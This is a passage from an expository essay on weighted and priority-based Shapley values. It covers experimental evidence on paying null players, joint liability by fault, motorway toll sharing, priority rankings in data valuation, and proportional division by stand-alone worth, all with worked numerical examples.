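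Theorists have also looked for a weaker condition to replace the null-player condition. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) considers adding a second game in which one player is null. Its condition allows that player's payoff to change, but the change can depend only on the second game's total profit, not on which coalitions produce it. The Shapley value, equal division and all mixtures of the two satisfy this condition. So does the additive correction with fixed scores, which shows that the condition alone does not guarantee reasonable payoffs.

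### What people pay a null player

Experiments give some evidence on whether people accept the null-player condition. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people to divide money among three others. In one version, the three were musicians who could earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. The deciders received a fixed fee, so they had no financial interest in the result.

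De Clippel and Rozen's experiment had 286 decision makers at Brown University, seven games and three treatments. In the first treatment, the recipients earned the worths of their coalitions by answering quiz questions. In the second, they received the same worths at random. The recipients in both were real people, and one randomly chosen decision determined their pay. The third treatment used the imaginary musicians and multiplied all amounts by ten. De Clippel and Rozen's analysis excluded twelve decision makers who divided the money unequally even when all three recipients were interchangeable.

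In one game, recipients 1 and 2 produced the whole profit and recipient 3 was a null player. The average decision maker still gave recipient 3 a substantial amount.

| Treatment | Profit | Average paid to the null player | Weight on the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients answered a quiz | $60 | $11.34 | 0.368 |
| Random worths | $60 | $13.00 | 0.369 |
| Imaginary musicians | $600 | $95.44 | 0.613 |

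The last column comes from a model in which people mix the Shapley value with an equal split. With one number per treatment, the model explains more than 97 per cent of the variation in average payoffs. In the musicians' game, for example, the Shapley value is $400, $300 and $200, and the average decision was about $374, $296 and $231. The only division in the core, $500, $300 and $100, was much further from what people chose.

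Another of the games is Shapley's glove market, where a pair sells for $40. Decision makers in the quiz treatment recognised that the owner of the scarce glove contributed more, but gave that owner $17.70 on average, less than the $26.67 under the Shapley value or the $40 in the core.

This supports paying null players, but it supports capability scores less strongly. The decision makers mixed the Shapley value with equal shares and received no information about anyone's ability, risk or investment. They gave the Shapley value almost the same weight whether or not the recipients had earned the worths. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that the decision makers may have treated the quiz results as random because they did not know how hard the questions were. The decision makers were also impartial, whereas partners in an alliance have a stake in the division.

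The mixture also fits less well when players can earn something alone, as most firms can. All of de Clippel and Rozen's recipients had a stand-alone worth of zero. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, varied the stand-alone worths in two online experiments and analysed the answers of 75 and 74 people. In some games, players A and B earned the same amount alone, but A added more to the other coalitions. The Shapley value was 30 for A and 15 each for B and C. Most answers fell between an equal split of 20 each and a split of 30, 30 and 0, so people treated A and B alike and gave C little. Their divisions violated additivity and the null-player condition.

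D'Eon and Larson conclude that people give much more importance to stand-alone worths than the Shapley value does. Among the rules that use scores, the one that first pays each partner its stand-alone worth comes closest to that view. An additive correction that leaves B with less than it earns alone would probably seem unfair to many of these people, although neither experiment tested such a rule.

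### Counting capability twice

A firm is paid twice for a capability if it has already increased the profit that the partners are dividing and also earns the firm a higher score. Suppose C hires engineers who increase its profit with A by 12, whether or not B takes part. The worth of A and C rises from 62 to 74, and the worth of all three firms from 90 to 102.

| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
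| Shapley value without the engineers | 54.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Shapley value with the engineers | 60.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| Weighted Shapley value with the engineers, 1:1:3 | 53.2 | 17.2 | 31.6 |
| Additive correction with the engineers, scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 46.4 | 4.4 | 51.2 |

Under the Shapley value, C already receives another 6 for its engineers. A also gains 6, because the engineers produce the extra profit only when C works with A. If the partners then give C a score of 0.6 for the same engineers, the additive correction raises C's payoff to 51.2. The engineers have added 12 to the venture's profit and 33.2 to C's payoff, and the other two firms are worse off than before C hired them.

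Weights inside the Shapley value can have the same effect on a smaller scale. With weights of 1:1:3, C gains 13.6 compared with the original Shapley value, still more than the engineers produce. A and B each lose 0.8. Weighting the dividends therefore does not solve the problem if the weights measure something the worths already include.

Some of the factors in the alliance studies pay a firm again for a contribution that the Shapley value already rewards. Ru's score for a firm's status in the alliance takes account of how easily the others could replace it. A firm that is hard to replace adds a great deal to the coalitions it joins, and the Shapley value already pays it for that. Ru nevertheless explains the railway's larger correction by saying that nobody can replace its services. In Chen, Guo and colleagues' model, the retailer's sales effort increases demand and therefore what the coalitions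 it joins are worth. Their second rule then pays the retailer again for the same increase.

The objection does not apply to unpaid hours or to a risk that the worths leave out, so partners need to check each factor separately. If a cost is easy to measure, they can repay it before dividing the profit instead of turning it into a score.

In *A Hybrid Cooperative Game and Shapley Value Approach for Knowledge Sharing*, Jafari, Naghdi and Akhavan avoid the double payment by including capability only in the coalitions' worths. They study an Iranian gearbox alliance between the manufacturer Mega Motor and its suppliers. One of their variables is absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from its partners, which increases with its investment in knowledge and the quality of its equipment. A firm with more absorptive capacity gains more knowledge from cooperating, and that knowledge raises the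 coalition's output and lowers its production costs. They subtract the cost of coordination and apply the ordinary Shapley value to the resulting profits.

Under this approach, a firm is paid for a capability only if it increases the profit of some coalition, and the firm shares the increase with the partners who make it possible. The Shapley value still satisfies all four of its conditions. Partners can also use the coalitions' worths to check whether any group could do better by leaving, without having to choose scores.

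The published numbers are less convincing than the idea. With the stated parameters, a firm that invests $2,000 has an absorptive capacity of at least 0.86 out of 1, so the variable barely distinguishes a small supplier from a manufacturer that invests millions. The reported profit shares are also inconsistent. Mega Motor earns $5 million alone, its partner earns $1 million, and together they earn $9.5 million if they share knowledge. The Shapley value would give Mega Motor $6.75 million and its partner $2.75 million. Jafari and colleagues report $8 million and $1.5 million in their table, which gives Mega Motor 84 per cent of the total, but elsewhere they put its share at 60 per cent.

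Adjusting coalition worths for capability also requires much more information than scoring individual firms. Someone has to estimate what every coalition would earn, including those that have never worked together, and a firm with a low payoff has a strong incentive to dispute the estimates.

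## Weights drawn from fault, road use, priority and stand-alone worth, 1998 to 2026

Partners who distrust expert scores can instead base weights on facts already recorded for another purpose, as Kalai and Samet did with group size. For example, a court may have assessed each party's fault, a toll tariff may list the length of each road, and accounts may show what each firm earns alone. Whether these weights have the intended effect still depends on the game.

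### Fault

A driver injures a pedestrian and causes €30,000 of harm. A surgeon then botches the operation, which adds €24,000, and a clinic fails to treat the resulting infection, which adds €36,000. All three are at fault and together owe the victim €90,000. In 2013, Dehez and Ferey's *How to share joint liability* proposed a cooperative game for dividing such debts.

In this game, the worth of a group is the harm its members would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. The driver alone would have caused €30,000 of harm. The surgeon alone would have caused none, because the pedestrian would not have needed an operation. The driver and the surgeon together would have caused €54,000, but the driver and the clinic would have caused only €30,000, since there would have been no infection to treat. The dividends are therefore €30,000 for the driver, €24,000 for the driver and the surgeon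 together, and €36,000 for all three.

Causation determines these worths, and the court's assessment of fault determines the weights. If party j's act adds harm d_j to what the earlier parties caused, party i pays the sum of

w_i / (w_1 + … + w_j) × d_j

over its own act and all later ones. Suppose the court rates the fault of the driver, the surgeon and the clinic as 1:3:2.

| Harm | Amount | Driver | Surgeon | Clinic |
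|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| Operation | 24 | 6 | 18 | – |
| Infection | 36 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 42 | 36 | 12 |

With equal weights, the driver would pay 54, the surgeon 24 and the clinic 12. The driver pays at least the 30 that the driver alone would have caused, and the clinic pays at most the 36 that its lapse added, regardless of how serious each one's fault was.

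No dividend is negative, so every set of weights gives a division in the core. Here, that means no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm its good behaviour would have prevented. Dehez and Ferey call such a judgment fair and show that the weights can be calculated from the payments. If a court orders payments of 42, 36 and 12, for example, the clinic pays a third of the last harm and must have a third of the total weight. The surgeon's payment then implies half the weight, leaving a sixth for the driver. An appeal court could use this calculation to check a judgment against the findings on fault. But a judge could also choose the payments first and present the resulting weights as findings.

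In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that the weighted value matches an established legal procedure. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, courts divide harm first by causation and then by responsibility. In a preface to their working paper, the economist Bruno Deffains describes a similar French rule, under which parties at fault contribute according to the gravity of their fault and its causal role. If nobody is at fault, only the causal role counts, and if that cannot settle the matter, the parties pay equal shares.

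The method works less well when the harms do not follow one another. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, discuss two people who simultaneously light separate fires, either of which would have burned down the house. Under the usual legal test, neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway. In the cooperative game, each person's stand-alone value is the full loss, so if the house is worth 90, the dividend of the pair is 90 − 90 − 90 = −90.

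With equal weights, each person pays 45. If the second person is twice as much at fault and so has twice the weight, that person is credited with 60 of the −90 and pays only 30, while the first person pays 60. Shapley's cost rule, which applies the weights to the dual game, would reverse these payments, so the person more at fault would pay more, as intended. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use a separate class of games for such cases and apply the ordinary Shapley value. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* similarly distinguishes cartel damages, which arise simultaneously, from harms that follow in sequence.

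A court must also estimate the harm in cases that did not occur. In an example from Lando and Schweizer, one firm emits 15 units of pollution and another emits 25, where the legal limit is 10 each. The harm is the square of total emissions, or 1,600. Lawful emissions would have caused 400, so the firms' negligence added 1,200. The first firm's excess alone would have added 225 and the second's alone 825, which leaves a joint dividend of 150. With equal weights, the firms split this dividend equally and pay 300 and 900 in total.

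If the court cannot tell what harm lawful emissions would have caused, it might compare the actual harm with the harm from no emissions. The firms would then have caused 225 and 625 alone, and the joint dividend would be 750. They would pay 600 and 1,000, which raises the first firm's share from 25 to 37.5 per cent. Keeping the original comparison and weighting the firms 1:3 for their excess emissions would lower the first firm's share only to about 22 per cent. Those weights would also count the excess twice, since it already determines the worths.

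### Road use

A driver who crosses several privately run motorway segments may pay a single toll, which the operators must divide. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (Shan and Chu, 2026) treats the segments as players. The worth of a group of segments is the total toll from trips that use only segments in that group.

In a three-player example, players 1 and 2 earn 60 together, players 2 and 3 earn 30 together, and nobody earns anything alone. If the players are motorway segments, these amounts are the tolls from two kinds of trip, one using segments 1 and 2 and the other using segments 2 and 3. All three segments together earn only the sum of these tolls, so the full group has no dividend of its own.

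| Trips | Tolls | Equal weights | Weights 1:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments 1 and 2 | 60 | 30, 30, 0 | 20, 40, 0 |
| Segments 2 and 3 | 30 | 0, 15, 15 | 0, 20, 10 |
| Total | 90 | 30, 45, 15 | 20, 60, 10 |

The weights come from the tariff. For tolls based on distance, a segment's weight is its length times a multiplier that the tariff may set for particular kinds of road. For fixed surcharges, a segment's weight is its surcharge. If a trip crosses segments with surcharges of 2, 0 and 1, and such trips bring in 90 in surcharges, the segments receive 60, 0 and 30. The final division is the sum of two weighted Shapley values, one for each kind of revenue.

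The weights of 1:2:1 would fit a road whose middle segment is twice as long as each of the others. A driver who uses segments 1 and 2 then pays for three units of length, two of them on segment 2, and segment 2 receives two thirds of the toll. Shan and Chu show that whenever tolls follow the tariff exactly, each segment receives what drivers paid for using it, so an accountant could calculate the division from traffic counts without game theory. The weighted value is more useful when revenue departs from the tariff. For example, it spreads a discount on a whole trip over the segments by weight.

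Tolls are never negative, so neither are the dividends. A larger weight never reduces a segment's payment, and each component's division is in the core of its game. Shan and Chu also prove that their rule is the only one that settles distance tolls and surcharges separately, pays no surcharge revenue to segments without a surcharge, and meets four conditions similar to those of Nowak and Radzik. The four conditions are efficiency, additivity, no payment for a segment that no paying trip uses, and payments proportional to weight for two segments that every paying trip uses.

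Their second characterization resembles the balanced contributions of the previous theory. It compares what segments lose, relative to their weights, when trips through the other segments are cancelled. The comparison uses averages over connected groups of segments, but under the weighted rule it also holds for every pair.

A larger example shows how much traffic data the method can require. Drivers can travel from s to t through either a or b, and some drivers travel from a to b through s. Shan and Chu compare the division before and after 20 cars and 10 lorries switch from the route through a to the route through b. The total toll revenue is 1,590 in both cases, and the number of vehicles travelling from s to t is the same.

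| Segment | Weighted length | Surcharge | Payment before | Payment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to a | 2 | 0 | 280 | 200 |
| a to t | 4 | 2 | 560 | 340 |
| s to b | 3 | 1 | 450 | 600 |
| b to t | 3 | 1 | 300 | 450 |

Operators who know only where vehicles enter and leave the network therefore cannot calculate the division. They need records or good estimates of the routes drivers took.

A tariff measures what drivers pay for a segment, which may differ from what the segment makes possible. Before the switch, drivers pay 160 in surcharges on the route through a. All of it goes to the segment from a to t because the rule leaves segments without surcharges out of the surcharge game, although these drivers also needed the segment from s to a. An operator that considers its segment indispensable could object to this exclusion, whatever the weights.

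The worths also assume that drivers cancel their trips if a segment closes. In practice, many would switch to the other route, so a group without the closed segment could earn more than its worth in the game. Shan and Chu leave rerouting to future work. Their weights are suitable for dividing tolls already collected, but would give a poor estimate of the bargaining power of an operator that threatens to close its road.

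### Priority

Sometimes the available information is a ranking, which may be incomplete. Suppose A has priority over B in the three-firm venture, but nobody has ranked C against either. Kalai and Samet's classes cannot represent this, because C would have to be on the same level as both A and B.

Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022), in *A characterization of the family of Weighted priority values*, allow partial rankings and split each dividend by weight among the coalition members whom no other member outranks. With equal weights, A takes all of the 12 that it produces with B, whom it outranks. Neither A nor C outranks the other, so they split equally the 12 that they produce together and the 6 that requires all three. The payoffs are 61 for A, 10 for B and 19 for C.

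Lee and colleagues instead use a partial ranking to rule out arrival orders. If B must arrive before A, A again takes their whole dividend, and three orders remain: B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A. To find the chance of an order, they work backwards from the last player. At each step, the candidates are the remaining players who could come last without violating the ranking. If there are m candidates and the order places player i last among those remaining, the step contributes the factor

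m × w_i / (total weight of the candidates).

The chance of the order is proportional to the product of these factors. With equal weights, every factor is 1, so the three orders are equally likely. Without m, the order B, A, C would have a chance of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

| Rule, with A ranked above B | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted priority value | 1:1:1 | 61.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
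| Priority-Aware Shapley Value | 1:1:1 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Weighted priority value | 1:1:3 | 56.5 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| Priority-Aware Shapley Value | 1:1:3 | 59.2 | 10.0 | 20.8 |

The two rules treat C differently, although C is not in the ranking. The priority value with equal weights splits the joint dividend of A and C equally, whereas the Priority-Aware Shapley Value gives A two thirds of it, because A comes after C in two of the three permitted orders. A's priority over B therefore also gives A an advantage over C, which the partners may not have intended.

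A more serious problem is that the priority value can give a negative payoff to a player who never reduces the worth of a group by joining it. Suppose a job worth 1 requires B, D and either A or C. A outranks B and D, and C is unranked. The dividends are 1 for A, B and D, 1 for B, C and D, and −1 for all four. With equal weights, C receives a third of the dividend it shares with B and D. Because A outranks B and D, only A and C share the dividend of the full group, so C bears half of the −1. C's payoff is therefore 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Averaging a player's contributions over arrival orders cannot produce such a result, and the Priority-Aware Shapley Value with equal weights pays each of the four players 1/4.

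Béal and colleagues characterize their rules by efficiency and three other conditions. First, removing a player must not affect anyone that player outranks. Second, moving a null player within the ranking must not affect the others. Third, the rules must satisfy Casajus's superweak differential marginality, limited to pairs of players outranked by exactly the same players. These conditions respect the ranking, but they do not imply Kalai and Samet's positivity axiom, as C's negative payoff shows.

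Lee and colleagues designed their rule for valuing data used to train machine-learning systems. If an original image and its copy are equally useful, and each adds nothing once the other is present, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Requiring the original to arrive first gives it all the credit. Arriving early is an advantage here because a copy adds little once the original is present. A large weight makes a player arrive late, so it penalizes copies, although it rewards firms in the venture.

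In their main experiment, eight providers supplied 100 images each, and every image was a player. A group's worth was the accuracy of an image classifier trained on it. One provider owned original images, another altered them, and four used them to generate synthetic images. The last two copied images, and one of them also gave some of its copies false labels. The ranking recorded which images came from which earlier ones.

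On a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave the honest copier too much credit. A weighted value with two classes, original and derived, still gave the copier a positive payoff. A more detailed ranking could reduce that payoff below zero, and larger weights on copied images reduced it further. The ranking came from records of copying, but Lee and colleagues chose the weights themselves, using values of up to 1,024 for copied images because they expected those images to be less useful. The lower payoffs show that the method can apply this judgement, but they are not evidence that 1,024 is a better weight than 10.

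The ranking can be uncertain too. A second experiment treated 12 personal characteristics from census data as the players in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A simple ranking and a more detailed one gave noticeably different results. Adding or removing a single relation in the detailed ranking usually changed the payoffs by less than 5 per cent overall, but a few relations had much larger effects. Lee and colleagues recommend varying the weights and relations one at a time to find which need careful checking.

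Rankings can contain cycles, as when people comparing AI systems prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, therefore make arrival orders that violate strong preferences less likely instead of forbidding them. They applied this rule to 20 language models, measuring a group's worth by the quality of an answer that combined its members' answers. GPT-4 received 1.26 with no priorities and 6.85 when human preferences were weighted very strongly. Adding an equally strong priority for open-source models reduced its value to 1.05. The data and the model's contributions were the same each time, so the differences came from how the evaluator chose to balance the two priorities.

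### Stand-alone worth

The weights can also come from the game itself. In *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) split each coalition's dividend in proportion to what its members earn alone. In the three-firm venture, the weights are 40, 10 and 10.

| Coalition | Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 40, 10, 10 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
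| A, B | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | – |
| A, C | 12 | 9.6 | – | 2.4 |
| B, C | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Payoff | 90 | 63.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

Unlike a weighted value with fixed unequal weights, this rule treats symmetric players equally, because they have the same stand-alone worth. It also needs no outside information. However, the stand-alone worths must all have the same sign, and none can be zero. If they are all negative, the player who would lose the most alone receives the largest share of any gain from cooperation.

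Béal and colleagues recommend the rule for farmers who pool their land and labour. Suppose two farmers own 6 and 4 hectares of equally good land. They would produce 30 and 20 alone and 100 together, because teamwork doubles the yield. The proportional value gives them 60 and 40, in proportion to their land, whereas the Shapley value gives them 55 and 45. If one farmer sells a hectare to the other, the weights change with the stand-alone worths, whereas fixed weights would be out of date.

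Because the weights adjust automatically, the rule is not additive. Suppose A again owns an unrelated business that earns 90. If the partners settle the business and the venture separately, A receives 90 + 63.2 = 153.2. If they combine the accounts, A's stand-alone worth rises to 130 and the weights become 130:10:10. A then receives about 157.5, while B and C receive about 11.3 each instead of 13.4, even though they contribute as much as before.

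Béal and colleagues show that additivity survives when the players' stand-alone worths are in the same proportions in both games. Partners whose projects meet this condition can settle them together or separately, with the same total for each partner. For other projects, they need to decide in advance which earnings to include in the accounts.

A firm also has a reason to increase its stand-alone worth, even at a loss. Suppose C can buy an unrelated business that earns 10, with the purchase cost left out of the venture's accounts. C's stand-alone worth doubles to 20 and its payoff rises from 13.4 to about 25.7. C gains 12.3 from a business that earns 10, so C would profit even if it paid 12 for the business. Under the Shapley value, or any weighted value with fixed weights, C would gain exactly 10.

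Firms may also overstate their stand-alone worth. If C convinces its partners that it could earn 20 alone, while the other worths stay the same, its proportional payoff rises by about 5.2, from 13.4 to about 18.6. Under the Shapley value, the same claim would raise C's payoff by only 3.3. Audited accounts would help if the firms already operate separately, but less so if the stand-alone worth is a forecast of what a firm could earn after leaving.

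The venture is convex, so the proportional division is in its core. In other games, the proportional division can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty. In an example from Béal and colleagues, three players earn 4, 4 and 1 alone. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 12, −5 and 15, and all three players together earn 22. The proportional value pays 2, 18 and 2, so player 1 gets less than the 4 it would earn alone. This happens because players 1 and 3 split their joint dividend of −10 in proportion to their stand-alone worths, 4 to 1, which leaves player 1 bearing 8 of the loss. The Shapley value pays 4, 14 and 4, which is in the core.

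A player's final payoff might seem a better measure of importance than what the player can earn alone, since it also reflects gains from cooperation. In 1998, Vorob'ev and Liapounov proposed the proper Shapley value, in which each player's weight equals their payoff. Van den Brink, Levínský and Zelený (2007), in *The balanced solution for cooperative transferable utility games*, describe a natural way to look for it, which is to start with equal weights, calculate the payoffs, use them as the next weights and repeat.

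In the venture, A's payoff is 54 at first, then 61.6, 63.6 and 64.1. It approaches about 64.3, while B's and C's approach 12.9 each, a ratio of 5:1:1. With those weights, A takes 10 from each pair's dividend of 12 and about 4.3 from the final 6, so its payoff is again 64.3. A receives slightly more than under the proportional value because its gains from cooperation now also increase its weight.

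Vorob'ev and Liapounov proved that such a division exists whenever no dividend is negative. Van den Brink and colleagues extended this to all games in which no coalition's worth falls when a player joins, splitting a coalition's dividend equally if all its members have zero weight. They also proved that no player receives less than its stand-alone worth if merging separate coalitions also never lowers their total worth.

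The division may not be unique. If two partners earn nothing alone and 100 together, payoffs of 90 and 10 satisfy the rule, because weights of 90 and 10 produce exactly those payoffs. The same is true of 10 and 90, or any other division that gives both partners a positive amount. The rule therefore doesn't help these partners decide how to divide their joint gain, which is all they disagree about.

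Self-justifying payoffs can also be unstable. Van den Brink and colleagues give an example in which player 3 earns 1 alone, the other two earn nothing alone, any pair earns 2 and all three earn 3. The only division in the core pays each player 1. The rule instead allows payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 of 0, 1.5 and 1.5, the same payoffs with players 1 and 2 exchanged, or about 0.83, 0.83 and 1.34. The venture has only one self-justifying division, but in 2007 van den Brink and colleagues did not know whether the same is true of every game in which all players earn something alone and no coalition's worth falls when a player joins.
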